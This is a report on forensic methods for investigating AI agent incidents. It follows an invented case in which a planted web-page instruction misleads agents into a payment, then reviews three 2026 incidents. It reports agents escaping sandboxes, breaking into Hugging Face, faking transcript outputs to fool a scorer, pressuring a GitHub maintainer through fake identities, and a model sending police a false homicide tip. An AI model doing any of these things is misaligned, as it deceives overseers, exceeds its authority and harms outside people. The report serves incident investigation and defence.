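Shutting down all three agents would stop further payments but also erase their working memory. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends graduated containment, in which a company can withdraw an agent's access to one service within minutes and leave the rest running. Priya's employer should ask the bank to block C's credential and try to recall the payment. The employer can then pause the agents' processes, which keeps their memory intact, and disconnect them from the network. Pausing C alone would not be enough, because A or B may have saved the false approval to a memory store that later runs will read. Somebody also has to switch off automatic restarts and scheduled clean-up jobs.

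For collection, Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt a long-standing rule for ordinary computers, that investigators should copy the shortest-lived evidence first:

1. Memory of the processors running the model
2. The full input assembled for the model
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. Working memory of the harness
5. Logs
6. Document stores that the agent searches
7. Saved tool calls and agent memory
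8. Model weights
9. Training data and its history

By 09:00 the top three items are gone unless the company was already recording them. Weights and training data last for years, but the provider holds them. The party that suffers an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

The investigator copies the harness's memory, takes a new quote from each machine's security chip before anyone restarts the machine, and then copies whole disks. The investigator computes a digest of each copy immediately and does all analysis on a second copy. On the same morning, the investigator asks the bank and the model's provider to preserve their records.

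A company that runs its model locally has one more source of evidence. Murtuza (*Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, 2026) examined three programs for running models on a personal computer (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) under Windows and Linux, and recovered prompt histories in plain text. The programs store their files in different places, and llama.cpp has no standard installation folder, so an investigator has to search the disk for it.

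### What one agent left on a disk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual Linux machine, carried out a series of actions with it and saved a disk image after each one. Comparing consecutive images showed which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read the source code to learn what the files meant, and sorted the traces into five groups they call planes.

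| Plane | What it can tell an investigator | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the agent reached a decision | Reasoning text or summaries from the model's provider |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings, persona files and old backups of both settings and permissions |
| Knowledge | What it had learned | Daily memory files, a profile of the user |
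| Communication | Who told it what | Messages, attachments, chat-app settings |
| Actions | What it did | Tool calls with their results, logs of scheduled jobs |

The session transcript is the richest source and covers several planes at once. It stores each tool call and its result with the same identifier. A separate log records when each call starts and ends, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts, so an administrator who restarts it two days after an incident may destroy the only record that would expose an edited transcript.

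When OpenClaw starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the parent agent's instructions "user", so an investigator could blame a person for instructions the parent agent wrote. Investigators can often recover deleted sessions because OpenClaw only renames their transcripts. But OpenClaw doesn't save the complete input assembled for the model, which matters most for the theory that text was planted. Gruber and Hilgert could partly reconstruct old versions of memory files from the reads and edits in the transcript, but not changes that a person made directly.

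Gruber and Hilgert tested the five planes against published lists of traces from AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, and from ChatGPT's mobile app. Every AI-specific trace fitted the planes. The earlier AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly because its investigators had not looked for them. Gruber and Hilgert's own experiments used one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and did not cover main memory or network traffic.

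### Checking records before relying on them

The third, fourth and fifth steps apply the checks for signatures, attestation and grants, all as of 14:07 on the day of the payment. To detect gaps, Sardianos and colleagues propose placing separate recorders on model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, and having each recorder number its entries. If the numbers on C's tool calls skip from 6 to 8, an entry is missing even if every signature is valid. An action that bypassed the recorder leaves no gap in the numbers, so the investigator still compares C's bill with the bank's log.

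The links between agents need their own check. According to *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), signatures reveal impersonation and altered messages, but nobody can reconstruct a task's path unless each agent's task is also cryptographically linked to the previous one. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, shows the effect of a single missing link. Without the record of A's message to C, the investigator can't trace C's payment back to Priya, even if C's own records are complete.

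In this case the bills and grants pass, but the attestation evidence is incomplete. The employer kept the 08:00 result for A's machine and the reference values used to produce it, but not the raw quote, so nobody can repeat the comparison or check the original quote against a new one. B's bill contains the digest of an attestation result that nobody saved, and C's machine has no result.

The investigator also compares what the agents reported with what the harness and gateway captured. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* sorts such mismatches into invented calls, hidden calls, wrong tool names and wrong inputs. B reported checking the approved supplier list, but the captured calls include no such lookup, so this was an invented call.

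### Joining events into one graph

The investigator now draws the people, runs, texts, tool calls and effects as points, and connects them with labelled links such as "read", "wrote" and "delegated". *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a survey of AI in cybersecurity, describes how to use such a graph. The investigator follows the links backward from the payment, through C's tool call, A's request and B's report, to the planted page. The investigator then follows the links forward from the page to find anything else it affected, such as another team's agent that read it last week.

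Establishing who authorized an action requires links separate from those that establish the order of events. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs and traces can't in general establish which delegation an action belonged to. Suppose A was also buying toner for Priya's colleague Tom that afternoon. If no entry identifies the delegation behind the $4,800 payment, the log is the same whether the payment belonged to Priya's order or Tom's, so no analysis of the log can determine which. (The two assignments in the paper's six-event example are identical, but the proof works with any two that differ.) C's bill avoids the problem because it includes the digest of the grant from Priya's order.

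Some links will be inferences, which belong in a separate file. *HunterAgent* (2026), a system for reconstructing attacks after the attacker has deleted evidence, treats such links only as leads.

### Right answers without evidence

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how easily a guessed link can be mistaken for a finding, using 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill containing an account number, sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as its basis. Anyone can find the account number in the bill, but only a table matching "in-3" to the bill shows that the agent cited the bill.

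Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and had to identify the records the agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question had no supportable answer without the table, so a careful reader would decline to answer.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Correctly declined | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
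| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made 26 unsupported claims in 28 cases. Of these, 22 happened to match the full record, so a test that scored only the answers would have counted them as successes. Sonnet could read the logs, since it correctly located the value under investigation in all 64 cases, but it treated the most likely source as the cited one.

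In 11 cases the models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so their agreement did not show that an answer was supported. Even with the table, each model answered 15 of the 64 cases wrongly. A short program that matched text and looked up identifiers made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table, because it declined to answer whenever a link was missing.

The cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the tables, so the study doesn't show how often real records lack one. Keeping such a table requires almost no resources. If B's report cites "source 2" for Northgate's approval and the harness saved no list of sources, the investigator can report that the page contained the claim before B wrote it, but not that B cited the page.

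### Why a rerun may differ

Rerunning the agents to check the graph may not reproduce the incident. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute the variation to random sampling by the model, small differences in the assembled input, and outside services whose responses change. Settings files and folder layouts were the same every time, so they are safer to compare.

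Hosted models' output varies between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that tells a model to pick the most likely word each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this to rounding errors that depend on how the provider's computers group requests. A model run locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, did replay exactly.

Zhou measured this variation in nine models from seven companies, with repeated prompts at temperature zero and 5,400 requests in all. The main score was

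match = positions with the same character in both texts / length of the longer text.

| Model | Average match between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The average score was 0.538 for two answers from the same model and 0.114 for answers from different models. This score is harsh because one extra word near the start shifts every later character out of place. On a measure of shared words, the averages were 0.710 and 0.321.

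A failed rerun is weak evidence of tampering. The best cut-off Zhou found for telling one model from another was 0.146, and genuine reruns of Kimi K2.5 averaged only slightly more. The investigator should first measure how much the model in question varies on the same input, because Zhou's figures are for older models and are a poor guide to current ones.

Repeated runs of an agent can diverge sooner than single answers suggest. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compared identical repeated runs of medical agents. In three of its four set-ups, the typical run differed from the others at the first step, and in one set-up, the clinical content of the orders differed.

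### What recorded outputs can still show

An investigator can avoid the model's randomness by replaying its recorded outputs instead of calling it again. A copy of the harness receives those outputs and the tools' saved responses, with no connection to the bank. The harness is ordinary software, so it should do exactly what it did before. If C's recorded output contains a request for a $480.00 payment and an approved copy of the harness produces a request for the same amount, but the bank received a request for $4,800, something between the model and the bank changed the amount.

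In Priya's case, the replay shows no such change. The payment request in C's recorded output is for $4,800.00, and the approved harness sends that amount. C's instructions from A contain the same amount, so the investigator turns to A. B's report gave the amount as $480.00, but the instruction to C in A's recorded output was to pay $4,800.00, so the mistake entered at A.

The wrong amount still has two possible explanations. A's model may have misplaced the decimal point, or altered harness software may have changed the amount and then recorded the changed text as the model's output. A replay can't show which happened because it starts from that recorded output. The provider's copy of the output would show it, but the provider kept no copy because the employer has a zero-retention contract.

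### Testing rival explanations

For the supplier's name, the investigator can test cause directly. Sardianos and colleagues define the effect of an event as

effect = P(harm) − P(harm if the event is removed),

where P is the share of reruns in which the harm occurs. Suppose the investigator reruns B's reporting step 20 times with the recorded input, and B calls Northgate an approved supplier 18 times. With only the planted sentence removed, B never does so in 20 attempts. The estimated effect is 0.9. The 95% ranges for the two rates are about 70% to 97% and 0% to 16%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

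Rerunning a step with the same input also shows whether the decision was a fluke. If A's step produces $480.00 in 19 of 20 reruns and $4,800.00 in one, a model error is possible but uncommon. This result doesn't rule out altered software.

Shah warns that the step that carries out a harmful action is often not the step that decided on it. In Shah's example, an agent reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it, so blaming the refund call would miss the decision. Early steps can also wrongly appear responsible, because redoing one also redoes every random choice after it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial models with known answers, but Shah's demonstrations used mock tools, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects.

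Removing one agent at a time can clear everyone. Suppose two research agents had both read the planted page and both recommended Northgate. Without either one, A would still have had the other's report, so each has an effect of zero. Sardianos and colleagues detect this with a ratio:

ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of their separate effects) / effect of removing all the agents

For the two research agents alone, ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1, so they caused the harm only in combination. In Priya's actual case, removing A, B or C alone would have prevented the payment, so ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. But including A and C in the example of two research agents would give ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1, which would hide the agents' shared responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied such mixed cases.

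All these tests need the model that ran on the day of the incident. If the provider has replaced it or won't identify the version, Sardianos and colleagues advise withholding the causal claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want every list of possible causes to include an ordinary failure with no attacker. This keeps the investigator from attributing the $4,800 to the planted page merely because the page was malicious.

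### Language models as assistants

Three agents' records can run to thousands of entries, so an investigator will probably want a language model's help in reading them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested 13 models on 62 failed agent runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model received a whole run, labelled as failed, and proposed one replacement action at one step. Five times, the software restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. To exclude lucky recoveries, Canale and Soulis subtracted the success rate after replaying the original action from the success rate after the replacement.

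Grok 4.7 scored best, with a gain of 51.3 percentage points. This is useful, but there were five failures that no model repaired, and the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them. When GPT-6 Luna analysed the same runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. A repair can also work without being made at the original cause. If the bank's payment tool had rejected C's request, Priya's employer would have kept its money, but B's report would still have been false.

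These results and those of Yun and colleagues suggest limiting a model to searching the records, proposing links and suggesting explanations to test. The model should cite the exact location of a record for every claim, and an ordinary program should then check that the record exists and contains the claimed value. Asking a second model would add little, because both may make the same plausible guess.

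The evidence can also interfere with the investigator's AI model. The saved page contains an instruction aimed at AI agents, which the model might follow, so the model should have no tools beyond read access to copies. A hosted model may also refuse to analyse hostile text. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest arranging access to alternatives in advance, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment.

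### What happened to the $4,800

The finished timeline takes its times from the employer's clock. The bank's clock was three seconds slow.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The verifier rates A's machine "unchanged" | Attestation result |
| 14:00 | Priya asks A to reorder parts from approved suppliers, up to $500, by 18:00 | Priya's message; A's grant |
| 14:02 | A asks B for quotes | A's and B's bills; B's grant |
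| 14:03:20 | B fetches Northgate's price list, which contains the planted sentence | B's bill, step 3; saved page |
| 14:04 | B reports Northgate as approved, with a quote of $480.00 | B's bill, step 4 |
| 14:06 | A tells C to pay Northgate $4,800.00 | A's and C's bills; C's grant |
| 14:07:10 | C requests the payment, and the bank accepts C's own service credential | C's bill, call 7; bank's log |
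| 09:00 next day | A clerk finds the payment | Bank statement |

Sardianos and colleagues limit what a report may claim from each kind of evidence. An account pieced together from a log counts only as a hypothesis. A report can describe what happened if it has sealed records and proof that none are missing. It also needs a replay test to claim a cause, and it needs all of this plus an independent record from another organization to name a responsible person or company.

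| Finding | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bank paid $4,800 on C's own credential | Bank's log, matched with C's bill | High |
| The payment exceeded C's delegated authority in amount and supplier | Valid grants to A and C; the final grant check fails | High |
| The planted sentence led B to report Northgate as approved | Saved page; its digest in B's input; reruns with and without the sentence | Fairly high |
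| The amount changed from $480 to $4,800 at A | B's report; A's recorded output | Medium, because A's harness wrote the second record |
| A model error or altered software changed the amount | One wrong result in 20 reruns; a six-hour-old attestation result | Undecided |

The loss had three causes. The page led to the wrong supplier, something at A led to the wrong amount, and C's credential was broad enough to let the payment through despite both mistakes. The employer can narrow that credential without first finding out what happened at A.

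The investigator can't tell who planted the sentence. Northgate may have written it, or somebody may have broken into Northgate's website and added it. The only saved copy of the page comes from the employer.

### How the findings weaken without each record

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a standard for working with incomplete records. Fewer records should leave more possible histories, and the true one must always be among them. If removing a record makes a conclusion stronger, the investigator has wrongly treated the missing record as evidence that nothing happened.

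| Missing record | What remains | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bills of execution | The payment, the credential and C's limit | The route from the page to the payment, and the point where the amount changed |
| Delegation grants | The route and the payment | Proof of the limit that reached C, and of whose order the payment served |
| Bank's log | The payment on the bank statement, C's request and the reply that C's harness recorded | Independent proof of which credential the bank accepted |
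| Attestation result | Every finding about the payment | The only evidence that A's software was in its approved state that morning |

Losing the bills would weaken the explanation most. Planted text would be one guess among several, and even a saved copy of the page would not show that B's model had received it. Without the grants, Priya's message would still show what she wanted, but a manager could argue that A had received wider authority from somebody else, and Tom's toner order would then be a serious possibility.

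Without the bank's log, the bank statement would still show the payment, but only the employer's own records would connect it with C. An insurer could reasonably ask whether somebody else had made the payment with a different credential. The attestation result matters least here because it was six hours old. Without it, A's software would be in doubt for the whole period since the machine's last reliable check, not just for that afternoon.

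## What investigators of real agent incidents had to work with

Priya's case is invented, and few real investigators will find records as tidy as hers. Three incidents from 2026 better show the evidence investigators actually have. In all three, the agents were working for organizations that build or test AI, so investigators could read long transcripts that an ordinary company might never have saved.

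### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents left each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and found ways to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

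Several organizations held parts of the evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the contents of the Artifactory server and the alerts from its security monitoring. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own records (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). The agents had also stored files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used a Hugging Face dataset, which was public at the time, to send commands to the hacked workers and receive the results.

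OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool detected a scan of network ports | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of Artifactory under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that somebody had gained administrator access, took the server offline and saved its storage; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
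| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual calls linked to Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the last alert, about eight days after the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face had already cut the agents off on 13 July, before the agents' operator knew of the attack on Hugging Face.

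OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigators had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account.

Attributing actions to particular agents was much harder. Until early July, many agents shared one Artifactory credential by design, and the server did not separate different users' activity. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.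 The agents had given themselves names such as PHASEONE10841, and the investigators matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Working out the order of events took more work because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated those times and tested their method on 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times.

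Some transcripts were also false in places. The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked out how to replace part of the system that carried out their tool calls. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

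OpenAI's report, published on the same day, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant only attempts to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Both teams had the agents' written reasoning, but it did not settle which explanation was right.

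The three outside investigators could check a good deal, but OpenAI set the terms. They spent six days on its premises with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI limited the period they examined, could redact anything not already public, and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. They saw just one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun its decisions. They state in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

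A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the LessWrong forum blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data as well, to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

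Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Resets of the agents' containers had erased parts of many transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. An agent could therefore have changed messages before OpenAI copied them, although the investigators think this unlikely.

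The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One AI assistant overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the assistants but were not confident they would have detected it.

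### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times in total. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents in ten of the runs took against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

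AISI had the transcripts of all 122 runs and its own network monitoring, while GitHub had the accounts and the proposed code. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring exposed it on the morning of the 28th by detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

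By reviewing each run, AISI could attribute 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GitHub's records alone would have been unreliable for this, because accounts did not correspond one-to-one with agents. One agent used several identities and left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. The same agent also edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless after somebody challenged its code, so anyone who looked at the page afterwards might have seen the edited version.

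Outsiders could check more of this case than of most. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules. Anthropic examined the nine runs in which its model had misbehaved and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on 23 October 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its model, but AISI published its own analysis the same day. AISI had said in August it intended to have METR review the incident.

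Investigators were most uncertain about what the agent believed. In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers earlier break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of these cases to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This suggests that believing in a simulation may not fully explain the attack in AISI's test, but it can't establish what the model believed there.

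### Anthropic's review and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their page-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies.

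In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, the model submitted a message saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

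Anthropic's test logs and the Philadelphia police's files both contained the false homicide tip that Anthropic's AI had submitted, but the email that should have alerted the police went to spam. Neither side knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

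Anthropic could identify the model and its task from the log. The police had only a message that read as if a witness had written it, so they could hardly have traced it to an AI company by themselves. They could confirm the date of the tip and how they had handled it. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organizations in its report and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore has to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

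### Missing records and unread ones

A record is missing if nobody made it or it has since been lost or destroyed, and unread if it exists but nobody has looked at the relevant part. In the case of the police tip, the log was unread, and it was enough to establish what had happened as soon as somebody opened it. The pieces of transcript lost in OpenAI's container resets are missing, and Wijk and colleagues could not replace them.

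Missing records and unread records need different remedies. A company has to prevent missing records before an incident, by capturing events and storing copies where the agents can't reach them. It can still read an unread record afterwards, but the harm may already be done and the record may be due for deletion. A 30-day limit like OpenAI's default for API data would have deleted Anthropic's log of the police tip six weeks before anyone looked for it.

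Reading every record takes a lot of resources, and a search can miss whole groups of records. Anthropic's assessment of its earlier incidents describes searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests. The search found three break-ins at outside organizations but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The wider search found no other case as serious.

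After its incident, AISI also checked its old transcripts for similar behaviour. It had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

OpenAI's case involved both faults, and staff also underestimated relevant evidence they already had. Better records would not have helped much with that third problem. On 27 June, responders read the alert, correctly traced it to the agents' message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of how important the agents' messages were.

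All three organizations have since moved towards reading records while agents run. OpenAI wants its monitors of the models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, but it implies that the agents' reasoning already contained the needed evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, then alerts a person. AISI is also building live monitoring.

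### What the three records would have added

The investigators did not test how useful a bill of execution, an attestation result or a delegation chain would be, so their value in these cases can only be inferred from the investigators' published accounts.

In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, a bill of execution would have saved work more than it would have revealed new facts, because the transcripts already contained the agents' reasoning and tool calls. Exact times and run identifiers would have spared Wijk and colleagues much of their reconstruction. A bill that identified the run that wrote each file an agent read would have been particularly useful. On 19 July, agents using a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. If the bill had identified the run that wrote that material, an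 investigator could have linked the two runs directly.

The bill would probably have repeated the false tool outputs, though, because the harness records what the tool-execution system returns. A recorder in the operating system might not have been safe either, since agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI would have needed a recorder on a separate machine, such as one that logged every request to Artifactory.

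An attestation result could have exposed some of the tampering. From late June, agents installed plugins that let them run their own commands on the Artifactory server. Measurements that covered the plugin files would not have matched the approved values, but measurements of Artifactory's main program alone would have matched. Attestation would have added little at Hugging Face, where the agents got in through flaws in the approved software.

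Separate credentials for each run, which a delegation chain requires, would have helped most with attribution. Each write to Artifactory could then have identified its agent, and the investigators would have had to guess less about names. The chain would also have shown that the agents who handed out tasks on the message board had no authority to do so. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced to a single coordinating agent. But the agents joined in because they were persuaded, which a grant cannot prevent. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's credentials, which would not have worked for them if tied to the owners' private keys.

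AISI's transcripts were close to a bill of execution, and AISI could reconstruct the incident from them. If GitHub had signed a confirmation of each submission and edit, outsiders could have checked the sequence without relying on AISI. Attestation would have added almost nothing, because the agents did not attack AISI's systems and the settings that caused the trouble were deliberate. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no legitimate solution. A verifier that treated that prompt as approved would have rated it as correct.

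AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to avoid other uses or social engineering. Writing a delegation grant before the test began would have forced somebody to decide whether an agent could create accounts or contact strangers. A gateway could then have refused those actions, if it could read the traffic and the agents had no other route out. GitHub would not have checked the grant, so AISI would have had to do all the enforcement.

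In the police tip incident, a more detailed log would have added little, because nobody had read the existing one. With a software bill of execution that had a standard field for outside effects, a simple program could have listed every run that submitted data to an outside website, and a person could have checked that list each morning. For agents that use link shorteners, the bill should record the final address as well as the short link, or the program could miss the real destination.

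An attestation result would have been irrelevant, since there is no sign that anyone altered the software. A grant limited to reading pages would have turned the vague ban on "anything destructive" into a rule that a gateway could enforce. If the gateway had also added a label identifying Anthropic as the sender, the police could have recognized that the tip came from a machine and known whom to call.

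| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records and holders | OpenAI: transcripts, messages, alerts; Hugging Face: its own logs | AISI: transcripts, network alerts; GitHub: accounts and code | Anthropic: test logs; police: the tip |
| Operator's delay in detecting it | About eight days after the first data left Hugging Face | Up to three days | 72 days |
| Link to a particular agent | Names in messages, matched with transcripts | Review of every run | Log of the run |
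| Outside checks | METR and Redwood Research, with limits; Hugging Face | Anthropic and GitHub | Police, for their own part |
| Still uncertain | Whether agents falsified or erased more than investigators found | What the agent believed about its targets | Details of the other cases in Anthropic's review |
| State of the records | Some missing, some unread, some misjudged | Nearly complete, but read late | Sufficient, but unread |
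| Value of a bill of execution | Moderate: times and links between runs | Low | Low, except as an aid to reading |
| Value of an attestation result | Moderate at OpenAI, low at Hugging Face | Very low | None |
| Value of a delegation chain | High for attribution, low for prevention | Moderate, if a gateway enforced it | High, if a gateway enforced it |
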